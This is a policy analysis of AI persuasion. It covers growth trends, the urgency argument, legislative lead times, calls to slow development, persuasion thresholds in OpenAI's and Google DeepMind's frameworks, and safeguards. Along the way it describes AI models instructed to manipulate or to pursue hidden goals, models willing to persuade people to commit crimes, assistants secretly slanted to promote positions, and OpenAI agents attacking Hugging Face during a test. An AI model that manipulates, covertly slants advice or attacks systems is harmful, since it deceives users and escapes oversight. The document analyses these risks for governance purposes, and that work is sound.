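The effect per conversation can change within months, because developers can alter post-training and campaigns can alter prompts. But if nothing else changed, increasing AI's average effect in the first two experiments of the 2026 study from 13.9 to 17.9 percentage points would raise influence by only about 30 per cent.

The number of people who receive messages can grow much faster. Convos aimed for a tenfold increase in client campaigns in one year, and sending more texts requires money rather than a scientific advance. AI agents that can run a campaign for weeks could also make it cheaper to follow up with people who reply.

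The share of people who answer a stranger's message depends on habits and trust, so it will probably take years to change much, and it could easily fall. A rise from 1 to 3 per cent would do more for a campaign than any plausible improvement in the model.

How long the effect lasts seems to depend mostly on the people being persuaded, and there is no sign yet that better models make it fade more slowly. After ten months, AI had kept 14 per cent of its effect and human persuaders 5 per cent, but sampling error could explain the difference. A campaign can get around fading by talking to voters shortly before they vote. An assistant that people use daily could do so by returning to a subject often, if the effects of repeated conversations add up.

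The slow factors are already largely in place for assistants with a large audience. A developer could make such an assistant promote products or favour a political position by changing its instructions, and the change could reach every user the same day. The main uncertainties are whether a company chooses to do this and whether anyone notices, and trends in persuasive ability cannot predict either.

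## The argument from short timelines to urgent policy

Safeguards against harmful persuasion take time to design, adopt and enforce. The argument for urgent policy compares that time with how soon the harm could come:

1. AI with a harmful ability to persuade may arrive within a time T.
2. Safeguards have a lead time L, from the start of work until they are in force.
3. T may be shorter than L, so work has to start before the evidence is complete.
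4. Being late costs more than being early.
5. Governments and developers should therefore start now.

People who accept all of this can still disagree about which safeguards to start on, because L ranges from a day to several years.

### Whether harmful persuasion could come soon

The first premise, that harmful persuasion may arrive soon, is hard to deny because almost anything may happen. It is weak for the same reason, since lawmakers can't act on every danger that nobody has ruled out. So far, growth in training compute seems to add about 1 percentage point a year to the persuasive effect, most of the effect fades within months, and campaigns struggle to get voters to talk with their chatbots. A sceptic can reasonably ask for stronger evidence before calling persuasion urgent.

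Persuasiveness can still jump even if average progress is slow. GPT-4o became 3.5 percentage points more persuasive in less than eight months, and projections for late 2028 range from about 14 to 28 percentage points. To be useful, the premise that timelines are short needs a probability for each date and a definition of the harm.

Some harms may not require a better model. The company behind a popular assistant could slant its answers tomorrow, so T for that harm depends on when someone decides to do it.

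For elections, T also depends on the calendar. An ability that arrives in March 2027 can't affect a US presidential election until November 2028, whereas a shopping assistant can mislead customers on the day of its release.

### How long safeguards take

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the law entered into force in August 2024, its rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, and enforcement of those rules began on 2 August 2026. Since then, the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

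US states have moved faster. New York's RAISE Act requires large AI developers to publish and follow safety plans. It was introduced in March 2025 and passed the state assembly that June, according to Digital Policy Alert. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December and the final, amended version in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois was even quicker to pass its law, though not to apply it. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 3 February 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3312*, 2026). The bill was still in committee in May, when she put a version of its text into a bill that began as a change to a predatory lending law. The legislature adopted it 18 days later. The governor signed it on 6 July, making Illinois the first state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety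 Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits start in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

| Law | Proposal to adoption (months) | Adoption to effect (months) | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforcement for general-purpose models | 39 | 24 | 63 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Illinois's audits | 5 | 18 | 23 |

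For the EU, adoption here means the date the law entered into force, and for the states, the governor's first signature.

In both states, more than half of the lead time came after the bill was signed. Developers need some of that time to prepare, but some of it was the legislators' choice. According to the local station My Rewind 93.5, Illinois lawmakers moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028 while amending the bill. Lawmakers can also extend lead times after a law is in force. In 2026, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

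So L is not fixed, and critics of the urgency argument can say that governments will act faster when they have to. The EU's amendments also ban AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. The Commission had opened an investigation into the social network X over such images from its Grok tool less than a year before that date, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission did not need a new law to investigate, because it used the existing Digital Services Act.

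Lawmakers may not act as quickly on persuasion, because someone whose assistant has nudged them towards a candidate may never find out, whereas someone who finds a fake sexual image of themselves knows they are a victim. US states would also have to write new laws on persuasion almost from scratch, since the Illinois bill's definition of catastrophic risk covers weapons, autonomous crime and loss of control but not persuasion.

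Training methods can change much faster than these laws. The AI Act entered into force in the same month that OpenAI released the less persuasive of the two GPT-4o versions. Before the Commission could enforce the rules for such models, the more persuasive version had come out and newer models had beaten champion debaters. New York's 22 months are almost three times the gap between those two versions. Growth in compute alone would add about 2 percentage points over those 22 months.

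The next US presidential election is already close by these standards. New York's law takes effect two months after the midterm elections of November 2026. A state bill filed in January 2027 that took as long to apply as the Illinois audit requirement would apply from December 2028, a month after the presidential election. A rule that took effect in September 2028 would still be useful, though, because campaigns have the most to gain from conversations in the last few weeks before the vote.

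### Starting before the evidence is complete

This example uses invented odds to show the effect a late start could have. Suppose harmful persuasive ability has a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 6 months, a 50 per cent chance in 24 months and a 30 per cent chance in 72 months, and that safeguards take 18 months. The last column of the table averages how late the safeguards are across the three cases, counting zero when they are on time.

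| Work starts | Safeguards ready (month) | Chance of being late | Average delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 18 | 20% | 2.4 |
| In 6 months | 24 | 20% | 3.6 |
| In 12 months | 30 | 70% | 7.8 |
| In 24 months | 42 | 70% | 16.2 |

Safeguards started now will be late only if the ability arrives in month 6, while safeguards started in a year will also be late if it arrives in month 24. Waiting six months does not raise the chance of being late, because the safeguards would be ready exactly in month 24. The risk jumps after that because the forecast puts all the probability on three dates. A more realistic forecast would spread the probability over many dates, so each month of waiting would add a little to the risk.

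In the 6-month case, a safeguard that takes 18 months to put in place would arrive a year late even if work started today, so only faster safeguards would help. The 24-month case is the reason to start an 18-month safeguard now. If policymakers could cut the lead time to 9 months, they could wait a year and still be late in only 20 per cent of cases.

The conclusion also depends heavily on the odds assigned to each date. If the chances are 5 per cent for month 6, 15 per cent for month 24 and 80 per cent for month 72, waiting a year raises the chance of being late from 5 to 20 per cent. Someone who finds these odds more realistic can accept the whole argument and still feel much less urgency.

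Another objection is that this reasoning applies to every danger with a long lead time, and legislators have little time to spare. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) finds that criminal groups and government-linked attackers already use AI in cyberattacks, while the use of AI for manipulation is documented but not yet widespread. On that evidence, cyberattacks deserve more of legislators' attention. But work on persuasion can start with funding experiments and drafting a rule, which take up far less of their attention than passing a law.

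Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the evidence dilemma. AI's abilities change quickly, but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence of its effects on society. Policymakers who act early may adopt useless or even harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

David Collingridge described an older version of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time they know the effects, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The evidence dilemma is mainly about what policymakers know at a given time. The Collingridge dilemma adds that they become less able to change a technology as they learn more about it.

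The Collingridge dilemma applies to only some parts of AI persuasion. A developer can change an assistant's instructions in a day, however many people use it, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. Companies that rely on income from their assistants' recommendations will also have a strong reason to resist limits on those recommendations.

Both dilemmas are milder for measures that produce evidence, such as safety tests and incident reports. These are useful even if the danger turns out to be small, and they shorten the time policymakers spend guessing. According to Bengio and colleagues, China, the EU and the US have begun to introduce such measures.

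### When waiting is the better choice

The fourth premise, that acting late does more harm than acting early, is the most doubtful when applied to persuasion. Because changes of opinion fade, much of the damage from a late rule might not last. Rules about persuasion also affect political speech and useful advice, and a government could abuse them. But voters can't take back an election result when their opinions drift back, and a late rule can't stop people from using an open-weight model they have already downloaded.

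Early rules can also be badly written. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul said the first version of the RAISE Act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The legislature had agreed to clarify the bill, and she signed the amendments nine months before the law was due to take effect. The text was fairly easy to correct because developers did not yet have to follow it.

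A rule aimed at the wrong models would be harder to notice. The Illinois bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Judging by estimates of pre-training compute, a 2025 rule on persuasion with the same limit would have covered Grok-3 but missed the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which was more persuasive. Bengio and colleagues warn that a limit on training compute also doesn't capture the improvements developers can now get by letting a model compute for longer when it answers.

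The choice between acting and waiting depends on what the rule costs and what a year of research could show. Suppose the danger has an even chance of being real and, if it is real, arrives according to the first set of odds above. Being late for a real danger costs 100 units. A year of research would settle whether the danger is real, and policymakers can choose between three courses:

- Adopt the rule now. They pay for the rule in every case and are late for a real danger 20 per cent of the time, which adds 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10 units.
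- Wait a year and then decide. They pay for the rule only if the danger is real, but are then late 70 per cent of the time, which adds 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 = 35 units.
- Spend 5 units on preparing the rule during the year of research, and adopt it only if the danger is real. If preparation takes up 12 of the 18 months, the rule is ready in month 18 and the cost of lateness is again 10 units.

| Policy | Average cost if the rule costs 40 | Average cost if the rule costs 80 |
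|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 50 | 90 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 55 | 75 |
| Prepare now, decide in a year | 35 | 55 |

Waiting is better than adopting the rule immediately when the loss from the rule is more than half the loss from being late. If the danger has a 10 per cent chance of being real, waiting is better once the loss from the rule reaches about 6 units. In both columns of the table, preparing now leads to a smaller loss than either alternative, because it gains time without committing anyone to a rule.

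Preparation has this advantage only if research can settle the question. A year is long enough to test old and new models in the same experiment, or to find out whether models trained to persuade simulated listeners also persuade people. It is probably too short to show whether chatbots change election results, since votes are secret and the expected effects are tiny. Policymakers who want that evidence before acting could wait through several elections without getting it.

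### Measures for months and measures for years

A developer can recruit enough participants online to start testing within weeks. New kinds of test take longer to build. AISI, for example, spent five months on its hardest cyber test. New tests also have to be hard enough to measure more capable models than today's.

Disclosure is similarly quick when a developer already has the results, but laws don't always require the most useful facts first. From January 2027, large developers in Illinois must file a disclosure statement with the state, but it mainly lists contact details and places of business. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets a January 2029 deadline for the state's first report on safety incidents.

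Developers can also limit what their models do, for example by refusing to run political campaigns or by checking for slanted answers. They can act before harm is proven. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies strengthened the safeguards on new models because they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold for dangerous abilities. A company that committed in advance to do the same for persuasion would have less to decide when a worrying result came in.

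Voluntary limits are weak because they depend on companies choosing to keep them. Firms that delay a release for further testing risk losing customers to less cautious competitors, and a study cited by Bengio and colleagues found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. Limits on leading models would also lose much of their value once small open-weight models caught up, which might take six to twelve months, less than the lead time of any of the three laws in the table.

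Statutes take years and need institutions to enforce them, but they can bind companies that would rather not comply. The RAISE Act creates an office within New York's financial regulator that will write rules, collect fees and publish a yearly report on AI safety, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). Such an office has to hire people who understand the models before it can judge a developer's claims about them. Education is probably even slower, because schools have to train teachers and most voters left school long ago.

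In the example above, a test or a developer's limit with a lead time of three months would be ready even in the 6-month case. A statute that takes 18 months to put in force would not, but it would be in force by month 24 if work began now. Policymakers therefore have a reason to start both kinds of measure early, and the faster measures can produce the evidence needed to write the slower ones well.

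### Slowing AI development to gain time

Another approach is to lengthen T by slowing AI development. Support for this grew during 2026, including within AI companies. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* reported that workers called for a slowdown in July, and that Altman said he supported pacing the advance of AI's capabilities. Daily Sabah's *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked AI companies to slow down in September. By late November, some politicians and campaigners wanted to halt the AI race completely, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026).

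Amodei announced a first concrete step on 30 November. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic has postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. Amodei wants Congress to require all developers to wait 60 to 90 days at that point and to let the government halt development of models that are too hard to contain, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Also on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far AI may surpass human abilities and requiring safeguards before each further step.

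The main argument against slowing down is competition. Amodei himself called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A country that slows its developers may likewise fall behind countries that don't. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) quotes an expert who said in September that getting companies and countries to slow down could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. Altman and Brockman propose common standards for the whole industry so that careful companies don't lose out.

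Binding rules also have well-funded opponents. The RAISE Act's sponsors said that technology lobbyists and venture capitalists spent millions trying to block or weaken it. Federal legislation may have become more likely, though, because Democrats made sweeping gains in the midterm elections and public concern about AI has grown.

A general slowdown would delay gains in persuasion less than its supporters might hope. At 1.1 pp a year, a six-week delay in compute growth postpones a gain of only 0.13 pp. Anthropic's pause is also partial, since its smaller research projects continue, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Those projects could include post-training, which can make existing models more persuasive within months.

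A wait between generations could matter more. Suppose a new leading model appears every six months and harmful persuasion is four generations, or 24 months, away. If a 90-day wait added three months to each generation, the same progress would take 36 months. A 14-day wait would add less than two months in total. In practice, both waits would add less, since developers could keep working with older models and human researchers in the meantime.

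Developers could instead slow only the work that makes models more persuasive. For instance, they could agree not to reward models in training for changing people's political opinions, which would be a much smaller sacrifice than pausing pre-training. Hackenburg and colleagues did something similar when they withheld most of their 2026 conversations. Neither step would stop a group that collects its own data, but collecting tens of thousands of conversations takes time, which governments and other developers could use to prepare.

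## Rules triggered by a measured level of persuasion

A threshold rule takes effect when a test shows that a model has reached a defined level of ability, so nobody has to predict when that will happen. Policymakers who disagree about whether harmful persuasion is six months or six years away can still agree on what a developer must do once a model is capable of it.

For persuasion, such a rule needs four things:

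1. A defined level, precise enough for two people who see the same result to agree on whether the model has reached it.
2. A valid test, which reflects what the model could do to people outside the experiment.
3. Frequent testing, so that no model passes the level unnoticed.
4. A response that is ready when a model reaches the level.

### OpenAI's levels for persuasion

OpenAI (2023) made persuasion one of four risks tracked in its first *Preparedness Framework*, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act autonomously. It graded each risk from low to critical. The company promised to release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and to stop developing any model that still scored critical.

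| Level | OpenAI's definition of the model's persuasiveness | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Comparable to a low-quality article | Exceeded |
| Medium | Comparable to typical human writing, or to a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Exceeded: 12.9 pp for AI, 4.7 pp for ordinary online workers |
| High | Comparable to "a country-wide change agent" | No experiment has compared AI with such a person |
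| Critical | "strong enough to convince almost anyone" to act against their natural interest | No published result comes close |

The scale has a wide gap between medium and high. Champion debaters and professional fundraisers persuade better than a randomly chosen person, but they don't change whole countries, so a model could beat all of them and still score medium. OpenAI called these thresholds speculative. It rated GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5 medium for persuasion, so this part of the rule did not block any of them.

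### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

In April 2025, within three weeks of releasing the more persuasive version of GPT-4o, OpenAI dropped the persuasion category. Under its revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

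OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not go through the criteria one by one. It argued that many of these risks need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling AI-generated content. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (a public document on how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

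Whether persuasion meets the criteria depends mostly on how they define harm. A swung election would count as severe only if deaths or huge economic losses followed. Human canvassers could already change minds in 2021, but OpenAI's test of newness includes scale and cost, and no campaign could then afford millions of individual conversations. Changes of opinion are partly remediable because they fade, but an election result remains in place.

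Critics replied that OpenAI had removed a growing risk from its framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who called the change a mistake "given the increasing persuasive power of LLMs". Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, argued that the change ignored people who may be especially vulnerable, such as children and those under authoritarian governments. Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but wrote that this "does not get OpenAI off the hook". He also objected that persuasion was missing even from the new list of abilities that OpenAI studies but has not yet set thresholds for.

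An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, defended the decision. He said persuasion is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Experiments since then have measured persuasive effects quite precisely, which weakens his first point, but they haven't shown which effects are dangerous.

The two sides may partly have different levels of persuasion in mind. A model that persuades as well as a typical person is a poor candidate for a list of catastrophic risks. But OpenAI's 2023 rationale described critical persuasion as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states and extracting secrets, which seems severe. OpenAI could have kept the critical level and dropped the others.

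### The framework in 2026

OpenAI began to revise the framework again in August 2026 because its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test, and its next model, Astra, seemed capable of serious cyberattacks. OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which described new work on monitoring, alignment and security but did not mention persuasion. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) listed harmful persuasion among the framework's risks that month, but that description matches the 2023 version, not the 2025 one. There appears to be no later version that restores persuasion.

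OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the spec now has five core values, including helping users make their own decisions, and OpenAI admits that current models do not yet fully reflect the spec. These rules describe how a model should behave, whatever its abilities, and don't commit OpenAI to delaying a release because of a persuasion score.

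Astra shows how a threshold rule can work in another field, cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level, and it paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI could act without having forecast when the model would reach that level, but its response was not fully ready. A reviewer had noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company had yet to work out what it would do about critical abilities. On 18 August, many Astra projects were still on hold while OpenAI moved them to more secure systems.

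Threshold rules also need staff to run the tests. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own. In version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), the threshold applies to a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The threshold also requires that this could reasonably result in severe harm beyond what would happen without generative AI.

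To cross this threshold, a model would have to substantially and repeatedly change both what people believe and what they do, on a subject where mistakes can do serious harm. Google DeepMind gives no figure for "substantially" and calls the threshold exploratory. It also sets a lower alert threshold, meant to show when a model might reach the full threshold before the next assessment. A model that reaches the full threshold needs safeguards and a written safety case before public release. The company argues against expensive protection from theft for such a model, because it expects manipulation to do harm relatively slowly and society to be able to defend itself.

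According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the model was more effective at manipulation than a baseline without generative AI, but not significantly more effective than earlier models, and it stayed below the alert threshold.

Akbulut and colleagues describe the method behind that result and extend it to nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro about public policy, finance or health. They then decided whether to commit to an action in principle and whether to put money behind it. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone.

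*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that the model was least effective on health and that success in one field did not predict success in another. Results also differed between countries. A reassuring result for investment advice in Britain is therefore weak evidence about medical advice in India, so a developer would need a separate test for each important use.

Tests that find no significant improvement over earlier models can also miss slow growth. Suppose each of four new versions gains 0.8 pp, but the test can reliably detect only differences above 1 pp. Most comparisons between consecutive versions would show no clear change, even though the total effect rose by 3.2 pp. A fixed alert threshold would reveal the rise, as long as the test stayed the same.

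*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, criticises the company for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The criticism applies particularly to manipulation because the threshold's definition includes no published figure, so Google DeepMind decides both what the threshold means and whether its model has crossed it.

### European law and other companies' policies

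The EU AI Act bases its ban on manipulative AI on harm, not on how persuasive a system is. Akbulut and colleagues explain that Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities only when they "cause or are likely to cause" significant harm. A model with a persuasive effect of 25 percentage points could be legal under this article if it harmed nobody, while a much weaker one that tricked vulnerable people out of their savings could break the law. Regulators need evidence of actual or likely harm to prove a breach, and much of it will appear only after release.

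Developers of the most capable general-purpose models who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to assess harmful manipulation before release, but they largely define for themselves what level of risk is acceptable. Goldman and Kahn report that some members of the European Parliament objected to a draft in 2025 because it made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary.

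Developers can't test directly for significant harm, because inflicting it on participants would be unethical. Akbulut and colleagues instead measured smaller changes in beliefs and decisions, partly because minor harm to each person could add up to serious harm across a society. But a company and a regulator could easily disagree about whether a given change measured in an experiment makes significant harm likely.

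Most other developers seem to have no threshold for persuasion. When OpenAI removed its persuasion category in April 2025, Mowshowitz noted that similar frameworks at other companies lacked one. Anthropic's equivalent framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has focused on weapons and automated AI research, and also appears to have no persuasion threshold.

Some researchers test a model's willingness to persuade rather than its ability. The research group FAR.AI found that many frontier models readily agreed to persuade people to commit crimes. Its follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that GPT and Claude models had become less willing to attempt harmful persuasion, while Gemini had become more willing. A rule based only on ability would not account for such changes, even though a model that refuses to help is less dangerous than an equally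 persuasive one that agrees.

### Testing after updates

The 3.5 pp gain between two versions of GPT-4o is the best reason to test updates as well as new models. OpenAI's 2023 rules required new tests whenever effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled, and otherwise often enough to catch any non-trivial change. The 2025 rules cover every new frontier model, but small updates only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". This is circular for persuasion, because a developer has to test an update to know how much more persuasive it has become.

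Google DeepMind checks versions of its models after post-training to decide whether they need a full assessment. It first looks at the model's size and scores on general benchmarks, and sometimes then runs lighter versions of the specific tests. General benchmark scores predict persuasiveness poorly, so a model could become several points more persuasive without triggering the full assessment.

Testing every update would be cheap compared with building a model. A test in which 1,700 people talk with the new version and another 1,700 have a neutral conversation would give an interval of about 1 percentage point either side of the estimated effect. At the $2.39 per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid on Prolific, each test would cost about $8,100. Testing five updates a year, roughly the pace at which OpenAI updated GPT-4o, would cost about $41,000. Longer conversations and several prompts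 might multiply that figure, but it would still be small for a company that spends billions on computing.

Time is a bigger obstacle, since recruiting participants could delay each update by days or weeks. A developer could first run a quick automated check, such as counting the factual claims a new version makes to a simulated listener, and recruit people only if the number rises. This would catch gains that come from supplying more information, but it would probably miss much of the gain from the reward model in the 2025 study, because that model raised persuasion far more than the extra claims could explain.

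### How early the alert must sound

A threshold rule works without a forecast only if the safeguard is ready to use. If the safeguard takes time to put in place, the alert has to come earlier, and how much earlier depends on how fast persuasion is growing.

Suppose a regulator considers an effect of 20 percentage points dangerous (an invented figure). An alert at 19 points allows for sampling error, because a model whose true effect is 20 points would score below 19 only about 2.5 per cent of the time. The alert level would have to be lower still to allow for any growth in the effect before the next test or before the safeguard is in force.

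| Testing and response | Growth to allow for (pp) | Alert level (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Every update tested before release, safeguard ready | 0 | 19.0 |
| Only new models tested, safeguard ready | 3.5 | 15.5 |
| Every update tested, safeguard takes 18 months, growth of 1.1 pp a year | 1.7 | 17.3 |
| Every update tested, safeguard takes 18 months, growth of 4.6 pp a year | 6.9 | 12.1 |

AI persuasion averaged 13.9 pp in the first two experiments of 2026, so it would already have triggered the alert in the last row. The regulator's choice between 17.3 and 12.1 pp depends on the same uncertain growth rates as a forecast of the date. This uncertainty doesn't matter if a developer can turn on the safeguard in a day.

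### Models that others can change

Testing before release works less well for open-weight models, because people can make them more persuasive afterwards. In the 2025 study, the small Llama model had an effect of about 6 pp on its own and about 9 pp when a reward model selected its replies. If the threshold had been 8 pp, the Llama model would have passed a test at launch and exceeded the threshold later, when nobody could withdraw it.

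A developer can partly allow for this by tuning the model for persuasion before testing it. In 2023, OpenAI planned to test versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, without safeguards. Its 2025 framework mentions such fine-tuning for models whose parameters it will release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. Even thorough tuning uses only the methods known at the time, and OpenAI accepts that any single test gives a lower bound on what a model can do.

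Open models also weaken the rules for closed ones. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without them, but it must announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind considers what similar models are already available when it judges whether a release is acceptable. Each additional model may add little risk once a free one can do the same, but if every developer reasons this way, the first careless release could loosen the rules for all of them.

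### Choosing a dangerous level

There is no agreed threshold, in percentage points, above which persuasion counts as dangerous. The same model can score differently from one test to another, depending, for example, on what the control group does. If a rule sets a limit of 20 percentage points without specifying the issues discussed, the audience, the conversation length and the control group, developers could choose a test that keeps their model below the limit.

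Comparing models with humans avoids some of this problem, because both face the same conditions. But frontier models have already outperformed champion debaters in text, and no study has shown that this changed an election result. Outperforming experts could justify closer monitoring. A rule that halted releases at that level would have stopped models that have so far caused no demonstrated catastrophe through persuasion.

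The danger also depends on the number of users, since a slightly slanted assistant with many users can have more total influence than a much more persuasive campaign chatbot with few. A regulator could set stricter limits for assistants with very many users. It would also have to test their ordinary answers for slant, because a test of maximum persuasive ability does not show what the company has told the model to promote.

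A limit on persuasive effect also treats accurate and false arguments alike. A model that persuades people to take an effective medicine could exceed the limit, while a less persuasive model that invents side effects could stay under it. A rule could require stronger safeguards only when a model is both highly persuasive and often inaccurate. This would rarely restrict honest persuasion, but someone would still have to set the limits for persuasiveness and inaccuracy and judge whether claims are false, which is difficult in politics.

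### Slower and shorter replies

A developer could prepare limits on the speed and length of replies in advance as one safeguard. When researchers held AI to a debater's pace, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 percentage points, to about the level of the coached debaters. A developer could turn such a limit on or off within a day, without judging whether each argument is manipulative.

The limit would have to apply to words per minute, since a chatbot could otherwise split a long answer into several short messages. The slowed models wrote about 33 words a minute, compared with about 136 for the unrestricted ones. A user could still receive the same material by talking for longer. At 12 claims in 14 minutes, a slowed model would need about 43 minutes to make the 37 claims it made without limits. Few strangers would discuss politics for that long, but someone who talks to an assistant every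 day might hear all 37 claims over a week.

A slow chatbot can still hold thousands of conversations at once, because waiting adds almost nothing to the cost of running it. The limit reduces the effect of each conversation but not necessarily the number of conversations. It would probably do little to reduce persuasion in shopping, where a short recommendation may be enough. People who run open-weight models on their own computers could ignore it.

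Slower replies would make assistants worse at much of what people want from them, such as explaining a medical result or writing a report. A developer could apply the limit only to political persuasion, but it would need software to recognise it, and a campaign could disguise its arguments as neutral information.

The experiment changed speed and length together, so nobody knows which of the two reduced the effect. If length alone was responsible, a developer could limit length without making users wait 90 seconds. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning people to a model with a speed limit, a length limit, both or neither. With 1,700 people in each group, this would take 6,800 conversations, about as many as the first two experiments of 2026 included with unrestricted AI.
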